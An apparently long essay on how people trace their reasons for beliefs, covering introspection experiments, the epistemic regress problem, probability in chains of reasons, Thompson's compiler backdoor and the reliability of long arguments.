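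Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly cause a person to make that choice. They found that outsiders who only heard a description of a situation guessed much the same influences as the people in it reported. On this account, people will often be right because the plausible cause is often the real one, but they get there by inference, as an observer would.

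The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Ben Newell and David Shanks point out that shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. That would favour the pair on the right even if no shopper cared about position. A shopper who denied that position had influenced her would then have been roughly correct about her own thinking.

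Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way around this problem in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately on 13% of these trials, and on no more than 26% when the count included cases in which they later said they had suspected something. On the rest, they explained a choice they hadn't made. Some pointed to details, such as earrings, that only the face in front of them had. Those details can't have caused the choice, because the participants had chosen the other face. Johansson and Hall called the effect "choice blindness".

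Picking a face takes a few seconds, so there may be little to remember. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried the same trick with moral and political opinions. They had 160 people mark how far they agreed with statements on a paper questionnaire, then secretly reversed the wording of two of the statements. When the participants read their answers back, 69% missed at least one of the two changes, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

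None of the participants in these experiments was defending a technical belief. A student who says she learned about electrons at school is probably right, because the obvious explanation for a belief like this is usually true. The experiments are more worrying for beliefs with several possible sources. Someone may say she distrusts a new bridge because the design looks flimsy, when she actually distrusts it because of a joke a colleague made last year. If so, an engineer who shows her that the design isn't flimsy may not change her mind, and neither of them will know why.

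### Thinking that one understands

The driver's chain of reasons would be stronger if it included something about how the bridge works. Most people think they could explain, at least roughly, how the things around them work. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people overestimate how well they can do this, and called the error the "illusion of explanatory depth".

*Understanding, fast and shallow* is the title of a later paper on the illusion, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

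1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, in which each step had to cause the next.
4. They answered a question about each of the four that required knowing how it works, and then read an expert's explanation.
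5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People's ratings of their own understanding fell after they tried to explain, without anyone telling them they had done badly. The fall was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, the plots of films or procedures such as cooking pasta, so it isn't just general overconfidence. Rozenblit and Keil's first group consisted of 16 Yale graduate students, but the finding has held up well since. Mills and Keil (2004) found the same effect for mechanical devices in second- and fourth-grade children. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, preregistered their hypotheses and analyses and found it again in three studies with 607 participants in total.

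Researchers disagree more about what the fall means. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suggest that the two ratings may measure different kinds of knowledge. Someone asked how well she understands a zip may think about how well she can use one or recognise its parts. After writing an explanation, she knows that the question was about causes. Her first rating may therefore have been an accurate answer to an easier question. This makes little difference for tracing, because a person who mistakes "I can use it" for "I know how it works" will still put too much into her chain.

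Explaining how something works is also different from listing one's reasons for a view about it. Kling, in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, quotes the summary of a 2013 paper by Philip Fernbach and colleagues that compared the two. They asked some people to explain in detail how a policy would work, and others to list their reasons for supporting or opposing it. The people who explained the policy then felt they understood it less and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons had neither effect. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated these experiments with larger samples and reported in 2021 that explaining still lowered people's sense of understanding but did not make their positions more moderate.

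That comparison counts against the simplest way of tracing, in which a person writes "because" and then whatever comes to mind. The driver can write "because engineers worked it out" without finding any gap in her knowledge. If she tries to write down how a lorry's weight gets from the road into the ground, she will get stuck, and the point where she gets stuck will show her something she doesn't know.

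Other people's knowledge can also make a layperson feel that she understands. In 2016, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb described made-up natural phenomena to participants. Participants rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists had explained a phenomenon than when they read that scientists hadn't, even though they were never given an explanation. The effect disappeared when the scientists were keeping their explanation secret, so it seems to depend on people thinking they could look it up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that search engines and AI systems will make this worse as answers become easier to get.

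Sloman and Rabb's result describes a particular mistake in a chain of justification. "Engineers understand why this bridge holds" is a second-order reason, and a good one if it is true. A person who comes to feel that she understands the bridge herself has turned that into a first-order reason without learning anything about how the bridge works. She now seems to have two reasons, but the second comes entirely from the first and adds no support.

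If people feel they already know what the experts know, they may see little point in listening to them. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion* (Meyers, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with economic questions. In the first study, about 200 Americans rated how far they agreed with two statements, such as that trade with China makes most Americans better off. Then they saw how 100 people had answered and rated their agreement again. Everyone saw the same answers, but half of the participants read that they came from economists and half that they came from members of the public.

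On trade with China, participants moved 0.17 points on a five-point scale towards the economists and 0.11 points towards the public. On whether the US should return to the gold standard, they moved 0.31 and 0.13 points. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Meyers and colleagues concluded that the source played no role. That conclusion is too strong, because both differences favoured the economists and a study of this size could easily miss a modest effect. Participants moved little on either question, even though 55% said they trusted economists' opinions on economic policy.

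In the second study, 399 new participants first had to explain, step by step, how the economic issue worked, such as how trade with China affects the US economy. They then moved more towards economists' views than towards the public's. The third study found that explaining something unrelated to the economic question could also have this effect, and the fourth found the effect across five economic issues. In the fifth, a control group again moved no more towards economists' views than towards the public's.

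The result with unrelated explanations is a problem for using tracing to find particular gaps. If trying to explain one thing makes a person defer more about something else, she is probably reacting to a general feeling of ignorance. That feeling helped here because the experimenters had already picked out real experts. It would presumably also make her more willing to listen to a fraud with the right job title, and the studies didn't test whether people can tell experts from frauds.

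### Does a belief need reasons that one can remember?

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that a person need not give up a belief just because she can't trace her reasons for it. He defended a rule he called "positive undermining", under which she should drop a belief only when she positively believes that her reasons for it are no good. He rejected "negative undermining", under which she should drop a belief whenever she doesn't connect it with an adequate justification.

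Harman's example is a student called Karen, who receives aptitude test results indicating that she is good at science and music and bad at history and philosophy. She had done well in history and badly in music, so she concludes that the history course must have been easy and that she didn't work hard enough at music. Some days later she learns that the scores belonged to somebody else. If Karen remembers that she decided the history course was easy only because of the test, she should drop that belief too. But she may well have forgotten, in which case Harman thinks it isn't unreasonable for her to keep the belief.

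In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave students false scores for their ability to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, then told them the scores were made up. Students who had received high scores still rated their ability higher than those who had received low ones. Harman took this as evidence that people don't keep track of which of their beliefs depend on which others, though many people read it as plain irrationality.

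He also thought that people are right not to store the grounds for every belief. Memory and attention are limited, and storing them all would fill people's minds with records they would almost never use. Since hardly anyone stores these grounds, a rule requiring it would force people to abandon nearly everything they believe. Like Hardwig in his argument about expertise, he rejected a standard because almost nobody could meet it.

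Goldman's "problem of forgotten evidence" brings out an odd consequence of Harman's rule. In *Internalism Exposed* (1999), Goldman describes Sally, who read in the science section of the New York Times that broccoli is good for you. She still believes it but has forgotten where she read it. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified. In a second version, she read it in the National Enquirer, a supermarket tabloid, but everything she can now remember is the same, including her general impression that she mostly learns things from decent sources. Goldman says this time her belief isn't justified, because it never had a proper basis.

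If Goldman is right, whether a belief is justified can depend on something that introspection cannot reveal. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, who think that justification depends only on a person's own mental state, reply that Sally is justified in both cases, though in the tabloid case she lacks knowledge. The two sides partly mean different things by "justified". Conee and Feldman ask what it is reasonable for Sally to believe now, given what she has to go on, while Goldman asks whether she acquired the belief in a way that tends to lead to the truth. A person checking a belief needs to ask both questions, because she can act only on what she has now but also wants to avoid beliefs from bad sources.

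Part of the puzzle goes away if Sally adjusts her confidence instead of choosing between keeping the belief and dropping it. Suppose that half of her beliefs about food come from newspapers that are right 90% of the time, and half from tabloids that are right 50% of the time. For a belief whose source she has forgotten, her confidence should be

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

If she then finds the old article, she should move to 90% or 50%, depending on who printed it. If she can't find it, she has no new reason for doubt and should stay at 70%. Harman is right that she needn't drop the belief. But if she has been treating it as 90% certain, what she knows about her reading in general is a positive reason to be less sure, even though she can't remember anything bad about this belief in particular.

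### Can a reason found afterwards still count?

A person who can't recover her original reasons for a belief can look for new ones. New reasons can support the belief even if they didn't cause it, which answers the objection that she would be rationalising, like the participants who explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Many people first believed Pythagoras' theorem because a teacher told them. If one of them works through a proof twenty years later, the proof supports the theorem even though it had nothing to do with why she first believed it.

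Keith Lehrer gave a stranger example in 1971. A lawyer believes his client is innocent of one of the murders he is charged with, because tarot cards said so. This leads him to re-examine the evidence, and he finds a complicated but sound argument that the client is innocent of that murder. The crimes are so horrible that nobody else can accept the argument, and without the cards the lawyer couldn't either. Lehrer held that the lawyer knows his client is innocent. Goldman found this unconvincing because, if the cards alone sustain the belief, the lawyer would hold it even if the argument were bad.

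They disagree about whether the lawyer deserves credit for his belief, but they can still agree about the client, because the argument shows that he is innocent. A calm juror who followed it would have good reason to acquit. The juror's position matters more than the lawyer's when the aim is to check a claim, so people can check a claim using a reason they found after they came to believe it.

A reason that someone finds for a belief she already holds can support that belief only if the reason would have been hard to find had the belief been false. The choice-blindness experiments show how easily people produce something that sounds like a reason, so merely coming up with one is very little evidence for the belief. She can use the content of the reason, however, if she can check it. For example, if a driver who has always trusted a bridge out of habit asks the city about repairs, the answer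 is evidence about the bridge regardless of why she asked.

She also has to look for evidence on both sides. Suppose ten facts bear on whether the bridge is safe, and five count against it. A driver who wants to defend her belief that it is safe could find the five favourable facts, check each one carefully and end up much too confident, even though every statement in her chain is true. Asking Kuhn's question about what someone who disagreed might say helps somewhat, because people then look for the unfavourable facts too.

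People may also find a new reason for a belief but still hold it because of whatever originally caused it. Someone who distrusts a vaccine because his brother does may cite a study in support. If the journal retracts the study, he can find another, since his confidence never depended on either. He can test for this by asking himself, before he looks anything up, what he would conclude if the study turned out to be wrong. Shtulman asked his students a similar question, and for 21% of their scientific beliefs they said nothing could change their minds.

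## Where does a chain of reasons stop?

Someone who has remembered or rebuilt all her reasons for a belief can still ask why she believes each of them. *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) describes a man who believes there is a poisonous snake under his bed because his neighbour told him that one had escaped from the zoo. The neighbour learned this from a police text message, so the man calls the head of police, who heard it from the director of the zoo, who heard it from the curator of the reptile house. Each answer is a good reason only if the man has a good reason to believe it, so he always needs a further reason.

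Someone who keeps asking why he believes something may stop at a reason, return to one he has already used, or go on forever. Philosophers call this the regress problem. The Greek physician Sextus Empiricus recorded it as a sceptical argument, which scholars often credit to an obscure philosopher named Agrippa. The sceptics thought all three outcomes were failures because a stopping point is arbitrary, a circle assumes what it was supposed to establish, and an endless series never establishes anything. They therefore suspended judgement about what was true but went on living by appearances and custom.

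### Beliefs that need no further reason

Foundationalists think that a chain of reasons can properly stop, because some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. Aristotle held that it is a mistake to demand a proof of everything, since every proof has to start somewhere. Perceptual beliefs are the most convincing example. A driver who sees a lorry on a bridge believes it is there because she sees it, without inferring it from premises about her eyesight, and it would be strange to call her belief arbitrary.

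Klein, in *Infinitism*, objects that we can ask a further question about any such stopping point. Suppose a foundationalist says that the driver's belief is a good place to stop because she formed it by looking in good light. Klein asks whether beliefs formed that way are more likely to be true. If the foundationalist answers "no" or "I don't know", the stopping point looks arbitrary. If he answers "yes", he has given another reason and the chain continues. Klein imagines a "Wednesday Foundationalist", who holds that beliefs formed on Wednesdays need no support. Nobody holds this view, because nobody has any reason to think that beliefs formed on Wednesdays are more likely to be true than those formed on Fridays. Klein takes this to show that people have reasons for the stopping points they prefer.

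A foundationalist can reply using Alston's distinction between being justified and justifying. The driver presumably needs working eyes to be justified in her belief about the lorry, but she doesn't need an argument that they work. Klein's question is about a different belief, that her belief about the lorry is justified. She might have no good answer to that question and still be justified in her belief about the lorry. Otherwise nobody could be justified in believing anything without first completing an argument, and small children would have no justified beliefs.

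Klein accepts that these are two different beliefs. But he thinks that once someone asks the driver whether her way of forming beliefs leads to the truth, and she understands the question, she is worse off if she can't answer it. This seems right, and it matters for someone tracing her reasons, because she asks herself such questions. Still, a step may be justified even if she can't justify it.

Foundationalism helps less with technical beliefs than with beliefs about lorries. The driver directly sees only a sign, and most of the steps from the sign to a belief about the bridge's strength concern other people.

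### Beliefs that support each other

Coherentists hold that a system of beliefs is justified when its members fit together well, and that each belief is justified by belonging to the system, so justification doesn't have to run in a line. This describes a lot of real checking. An engineer may trust a strain gauge on a bridge because its readings agree with his calculations, and trust his calculations because they agree with the readings. This reasoning is circular, but the circle doesn't seem to be a bad one, because the readings could have contradicted the calculations.

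The standard objection is that a false story can also fit together. Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1906 that the statement "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder" fits with a suitable set of other statements, even though Stubbs died in his bed. A good realistic novel is also coherent. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann strengthened the objection in 2003 by showing that the more coherent of two systems isn't always the more probable one.

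A coherentist can answer that a good system of beliefs must also include what people observe. The engineer's circle is convincing mainly because the bridge itself affects the gauge. If he explained away every reading that disagreed with his calculations, his beliefs would still fit together, but he could no longer learn anything from the gauge. Likewise, a layperson can't learn from vaccine studies if her beliefs about vaccines support each other only because she explains away every study against them. But if observations need this special role, they seem to have some standing of their own, which is close to the foundationalist's view.

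### Reasons without end

Klein accepts the remaining outcome, an endless series of reasons that never repeats. His view is called infinitism. Klein requires only that another reason always be available to the believer if she needs one, so she doesn't have to think of infinitely many. Each reason she gives makes her belief better justified, though never completely. How many reasons are enough depends on the situation. Infinitism fits science quite well, because scientists can question any measurement, and they usually stop when further checking would add too little to be worth the effort.

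The main objection to an endless chain of reasons is that nothing seems to get the support started. Atkinson and Peijnenburg quote R. J. Hankinson's comparison with an infinitely long train, in which each carriage moves because the one in front of it moves. Without a locomotive, it is hard to see why the train moves. Klein replies that reasoning adds support as well as passing it along. On his view, when someone finds a reason for a belief, the belief gains a new kind of support, which the reason itself may not have yet.

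A reviewer asked Klein whether a belief could gain any support from a reason that the believer had formed unreliably and had no grounds for. Klein said that it could, though not enough for knowledge. This is hard to accept, because people in the choice-blindness experiments quickly found reasons for choices they had never made, and it would be odd if doing so had made their beliefs better supported. Infinitism also offers little to the driver, who runs out of reasons after a few steps. The engineers may have a long series of further reasons about steel, but those reasons are not available to her.

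### What an inquiry leaves alone

Ludwig Wittgenstein offered another view of these stopping points in notes from about 1950, published after his death as *On Certainty*. He wrote that our doubts depend on some things being exempt from doubt, as a door can turn only if its hinges stay put. Someone doing an experiment doesn't doubt that the apparatus exists. If he did, he couldn't conclude anything from the result. On this view, taking for granted that a steel sample won't turn into wood overnight is part of testing it, not an oversight by the engineer.

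This explains why nobody feels the regress in ordinary life, and why a person who insists on doubting everything can't investigate anything. But it doesn't show that the beliefs people leave unquestioned are true. Wittgenstein thought everybody around him shared the belief that people couldn't get to the moon, and people landed there in 1969, the year his notes were published. He allowed for such changes, and compared unquestioned beliefs to a river bed, which also shifts, though much more slowly than the water. Different groups can also leave different beliefs unquestioned. A homeopath may treat the power of extreme dilution as something no experiment of his could put in question, and Wittgenstein's account gives his patients no way to tell that the homeopath is wrong.

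### Why a rule can't be one more premise

So far the regress has been about claims, but there is another regress about the steps between them. Lewis Carroll described it in 1895 in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Achilles offers the Tortoise a piece of Euclid:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
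- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but says he doesn't yet accept Z. Achilles tells him that he must, because if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise asks him to write that down as another premise, C. He then accepts A, B and C but still not Z. So Achilles writes down D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D too, but still not Z. When the narrator passes by months later, Achilles has written down about a thousand premises and is no closer to getting the Tortoise to accept Z.

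Achilles' mistake was to agree to write down C. Accepting a rule of inference means being ready to draw conclusions by it, and adding premises can't replace drawing the conclusion. The driver would face the same problem if someone accepted that the beam holds whenever the stress is below 355 MPa and that the stress is 200 MPa, but asked her to justify concluding that the beam holds. She could only restate the rule, and so could the engineer. Her failure to justify every step is therefore not evidence that the bridge is unsafe, because nobody can justify every step for any claim.

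Carroll's story doesn't show which rules to use. A gambler who has seen five reds in a row at roulette may infer that black is due, and he may say, like the driver, that this is just how one reasons. But he can test his rule by recording what happens after every run of five reds. If the wheel is fair, black won't come up unusually often. People can test a rule of inference by looking for cases where it leads from truths to falsehoods. They will use other rules to do so, but those need not be in dispute.

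### When reasons only make a claim probable

The traditional regress is easiest to imagine with reasons that guarantee what they support. Most reasons only make a claim more likely, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg argue that this changes the problem. They start from a long dispute between the philosophers C. I. Lewis and Hans Reichenbach. In 1929 Lewis argued that every probability must ultimately rest on something certain. Otherwise, he thought, one would have to multiply an endless series of numbers below 1, and every claim would have a probability of zero.

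Reichenbach saw that Lewis had overlooked the possibility that a claim is true even if the reason for it is false. Russell made the same mistake in a 1948 book and acknowledged it when Reichenbach wrote to him. Lewis was not persuaded, and challenged Reichenbach to prove that an endless series could give a probability other than zero. Reichenbach apparently never did, but Atkinson and Peijnenburg supply the proof.

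Let q be a claim and A1 the reason for it. Let a be the probability of q if A1 is true, and b the probability of q if A1 is false. Then

P(q) = aP(A1) + b(1 − P(A1)) = b + (a − b)P(A1)

The reason A1 has its own reason, A2. If a and b are the same for that link, P(A1) = b + (a − b)P(A2). Putting this into the formula for P(q) gives

P(q) = b + b(a − b) + (a − b)²P(A2)

Repeating this for n links gives

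P(q) = b[1 + (a − b) + (a − b)² + … + (a − b)ⁿ⁻¹] + (a − b)ⁿP(An)

Only the last term depends on the starting point, An. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, then a − b = 0.7, and after ten links the probability of An is multiplied by 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. As the chain gets longer, this term approaches zero and the sum of the other terms approaches b/(1 − a + b) = 0.2/0.3, or 2/3. The table shows that it eventually makes little difference whether the starting point is certainly true or certainly false.

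| Links between the starting point and q | P(q) if the starting point is true | P(q) if the starting point is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The starting point matters less as the chain gets longer, because each link passes on only part of any difference. Whether A1 is true changes the probability of q by 0.7. Whether A2 is true changes the probability of A1 by 0.7, and so the probability of q by only 0.49. Lewis was wrong, because q still has a definite probability when the chain is endless and has no starting point.

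However, if a = 1 and b = 0, each claim is true exactly when its reason is, and the starting point keeps its full weight at any distance. Exact unit conversions work this way, since a length in metres is right exactly when the same length in millimetres is right. The starting point also keeps some weight if a − b approaches 1 quickly enough as one goes back along the chain. In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, a − b is 3/4 at the link nearest the claim, then 8/9, then 15/16 and so on, so the starting point always keeps more than half its weight.

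### The links need support too

An obvious objection is that somebody has to know a and b. The limit depends heavily on these numbers (raising a from 0.9 to 0.95 raises it from 2/3 to 0.8), so one may ask for reasons to believe them too.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that people can measure them. Their example is a bacterium whose chance of having some trait is 0.99 if its mother has the trait and 0.02 if she doesn't. These numbers also give a limit of 2/3, and a laboratory can get them by counting bacteria. In a fairy tale, a power to turn princes into frogs could pass from mother to daughter with the same probabilities. The mathematics would be the same, but nobody would have measured the probabilities. So a chain of reasons still needs evidence about the world, which enters through the links rather than at the end of the chain.

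A foundationalist may answer that Atkinson and Peijnenburg have swapped one foundation for infinitely many. They point out that the new ones are different in kind, because each gives only the probability of one claim if another is true. They also allow that each link may need its own chain of reasons. The philosopher Richard Fumerton had objected that the regress would then branch in infinitely many directions. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that, under some simplifying assumptions, distant starting points matter less and less in these branching networks too.

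That answers the complaint that the mathematics must break down, but it doesn't help someone who has no evidence about the links. Two critics imagined a man called Carl, who is brilliant at calculating probabilities but can't understand many of the reasons those probabilities belong to. Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree with the critics that Carl's calculations don't justify his beliefs. A driver who made up values for a and b and got 2/3 would be in much the same position. Even with measured values, the limit of 2/3 is something like a base rate. It is how often claims at the end of such chains are true, and it isn't based on anything specific to this bridge.

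### Where a layperson's chain stops

A layperson's chain of reasons usually stops at an institution, as the driver's does at the engineers' universities. She stops there because she has no more reasons, or because nobody has ever asked her for one. A foundationalist would like the chain to end at a belief that needs no support, but hers doesn't, because it still makes sense to ask why she trusts universities.

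The table suggests that she should worry less about where she stops and more about the steps nearest the bridge. Suppose each reason bears on the claim only through the next one. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 in a long chain, she starts out about 67% confident in the claim. Finding out that A1 is true raises her confidence to 90%, while finding out that A10 is true raises it only to 68%. She therefore gains far more from an hour spent on the nearest reason than on the deepest one. At Fern Hollow, the step that failed was a near one, from the inspectors' reports to the city's repairs.

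She can also stop without being arbitrary. If she only needs to know whether q is more likely true than false, four links are enough with these numbers. Even if the reason at the far end of the fourth link were certainly false, q would still have a probability of 51%. Atkinson and Peijnenburg describe justification as this kind of trade-off, where a person decides how accurate she needs to be and goes back only as far as that requires.

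This advice assumes that the institution sits at the far end of the chain, but often the same universities trained the engineer who rated the bridge, the inspector who examined it and the people who wrote the rules they both followed. If all of them learned to leave something out, every link is weaker than it looks, and an influence on every link doesn't fade as the chain gets longer. Suppose that a is 0.9 at every link if the teaching is sound and 0.6 if it isn't, with b at 0.2 either way. Then a long chain gives q a probability of 2/3 if the teaching is sound and 1/3 if it isn't, however long the chain is.

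### A program that is clean only on paper

Software gives an unusually clear example of a problem that affects every link in a chain of reasons. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the binary code that a machine runs. Thompson (1984) showed how reading a program's source code can fail as a check on whether the program is safe, even though it seems like the best possible first-order check. Thompson co-created the Unix operating system, and he presented this work in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, a major prize in computer science.

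His trick depends on the C compiler being written in C. Programmers therefore need an existing compiler to build a new one, and the old one can pass on things that no longer appear in the source. Thompson's harmless example is a symbol for the vertical tab, a character whose code number is 11. To add this symbol, a programmer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source once and builds a new compiler. He can then replace the number in the source with the symbol itself, because the new binary already contains the 11.

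The attack uses the same method:

1. Thompson added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and mistranslated it, so that it would accept a password he had chosen as well as the correct one. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have become suspicious.
2. He added more code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces of code into the translation.
3. He built a compiler from this source and installed the binary as the official version.
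4. He deleted both additions from the source.

After that, the source code of both the login program and the compiler was clean. But whenever somebody used the official compiler to build a new one, the new compiler contained both additions and put the secret password into every login program it translated.

A person who had read all the source code would have had a true reason for thinking the login program safe, namely that the source was clean. But that reason no longer supported her conclusion, because the compromised compiler turned clean source into an unsafe program. She could check the compiler's binary, but she would use other programs to do it, and somebody had to build those too. Thompson said he could equally have attacked an assembler, a loader or the hardware's microcode, and that bugs at lower levels would be harder to find. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not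 totally create yourself." His subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software, so the reader of the source code ends up with a second-order reason, as the driver did.

Taken literally, Thompson's conclusion would rule out trusting any computer, because nobody makes their own chips. People can also find out more than it implies without starting from scratch. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes on the lecture, Thompson carried out the attack inside his organisation, and someone in another department noticed that the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself. If that second-hand account is right, a colleague detected the problem from a file's size without knowing what was wrong.

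The computer scientist David A. Wheeler described a more systematic check in his 2009 dissertation. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's clean source with a second, unrelated compiler. The result won't be identical to the suspect binary, because different compilers translate the same source differently, but it should do the same job. The checker then uses both binaries to compile that source again and compares the outputs. If the suspect compiler is unaltered, the outputs should match bit for bit. If it contains Thompson's additions, they won't, unless the second compiler contains the same trick. The checker needs to show only that the second compiler is unlikely to share this particular fault, not that it is trustworthy in every respect. This is the coherentist's method at its best, because the two outputs support each other after a test in which they could well have differed.

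The regress argument applies equally to every belief, including "2 + 2 = 4", so it can't count against one compiler or one bridge in particular, and it gives nobody a reason to look at the size of a file. It does show that anyone, engineer or driver, who claims to have justified every step has stopped somewhere without mentioning it. If a sceptic asks the engineer how she knows that her senses are reliable, she can't answer much better than Aristotle could, but she can call the city to find out whether it has made the repairs.

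## How far can a long chain of plausible steps be trusted?

A chain of reasons can stop in a sensible place and still have a mistake in the middle. Suppose an engineer's argument that a bridge is safe has twenty steps, each of them 98% likely to be right. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all twenty are right is then

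0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

There is a one-in-three chance of a mistake somewhere, even though nobody would have much reason to worry about any particular step. Small differences in reliability matter a great deal in a long argument:

| Chance that each step is right | All 5 steps right | All 20 right | All 50 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |

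For a 95% chance that all twenty steps are right, each would have to be about 99.7% likely to be right. *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*, an essay about when to act on one's own theories, lists overrating long chains of plausible steps as a common mistake. Someone who checks an argument one step at a time can easily make this mistake, because every step looks fine and she never multiplies the probabilities.

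If twenty steps are each 98% likely to be right but aren't independent, the chance that all of them are right can be anywhere from 60% to 98%. It is 60% if no two mistakes ever occur together, because each step is then wrong in a different 2% of cases, which adds up to 40%. If all twenty steps used the same table of steel strengths and went wrong only when the table was wrong, the mistakes would always occur together and the chance would be 98%.

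Two independent arguments for the same claim are much better than one. If each has a 33% chance of containing a mistake, the chance that both do is only 0.33 × 0.33, or about 11%, so there is an 89% chance that at least one is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a real example from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some critics feared would create a black hole and destroy the earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments:

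1. Several different physical theories imply that any such black hole would quickly decay.
2. If black holes didn't decay, cosmic rays would have been making similar ones for a very long time. The collider's could be dangerous when the natural ones weren't only if black holes could rapidly shed electric charge, and current physics suggests that they couldn't.
3. If they could, any black hole able to swallow the earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

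Each argument is needed only if the ones before it fail. They aren't fully independent, because all three rely on current physics, and a deep enough error there could undermine more than one.

### A broken chain can have a true conclusion

The 67% is the chance that the engineer's argument is sound, and the bridge may be safe even if the argument is unsound. For example, the engineer who left out the weight of the 20-metre bridge had a faulty argument, but the beam still narrowly passed once the weight was included.

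Ord and colleagues give a formula that covers both possibilities. Let X be the claim, and let A be the statement that the argument for it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Here P(X | A) is the probability of the claim if the argument is sound, and P(X | not A) is its probability if the argument isn't. Suppose that a sound argument guarantees a safe bridge, and that half of all bridges with faulty arguments are safe anyway. The driver's confidence in the bridge should then be

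1 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.83

In reality far more than half would be safe. If 999 in 1,000 are safe, the chance that this bridge is unsafe is 0.33 × 0.001, or about 1 in 3,000. Most of the driver's confidence then comes from how rarely bridges fail, and the twenty-step argument only reduces the risk by a factor of three.

### Arguments for very small probabilities

Ord and colleagues were mainly interested in experts who calculate that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose a report puts the chance of one at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. She should put the chance of catastrophe at about

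10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken. A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's figure, but it can be lower by at most one in a billion. A smaller figure in the report wouldn't reduce the reader's estimate much. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which considers how courts should treat such estimates, notes that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the reader put the same odds on a flaw in an argument for that figure, her estimate would still be one in a million.

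The chance of a flaw in experts' work is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff have every reason to be careful, yet they give the wrong dose about 1–2% of the times they give a drug.

Physicists have also made a mistake in this kind of argument. Before the RHIC, an American particle accelerator, started up, a key analysis took about 30 steps to show that the chance of it destroying the earth in one particular way was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the physicists had calculated. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed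 a gap in the safety case. It had treated the earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but if the earth had been destroyed, nobody would be around to observe it. After they corrected for this, the estimated risk was still under one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held despite the flaw in the original argument.

Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was flawed when he estimated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because the physics of his day didn't include radioactive heating. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the decay of one ingredient, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected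 metric ones.

A layperson can usually check only the calculations. Suppose an argument's theory is 99% likely to be adequate, its model 95% and its calculations 98%. The argument then has about a 92% chance of being sound (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98). If a layperson redoes every calculation perfectly, that chance rises only to 94%.

The formula is a basic rule of probability, so it holds for any claim, but someone has to supply P(X | not A). She can start by counting collapses when the claim is about bridges, but Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what the number should be for black holes. A person can therefore make the collider look safe or dangerous by choosing a different number.

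### Does every check need another check?

The reader's estimate that the report has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed could also be wrong. Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), argued that doubts of this kind would destroy all belief if people followed them through. The rules of mathematics are certain, but people misapply them, so a person should adjust her confidence in a proof for how often she has made mistakes. That estimate of her error rate is also fallible, so she should adjust for that too, and then for possible errors in the second adjustment. Hume thought each adjustment would take away some of her confidence, so an endless series of them would leave none.

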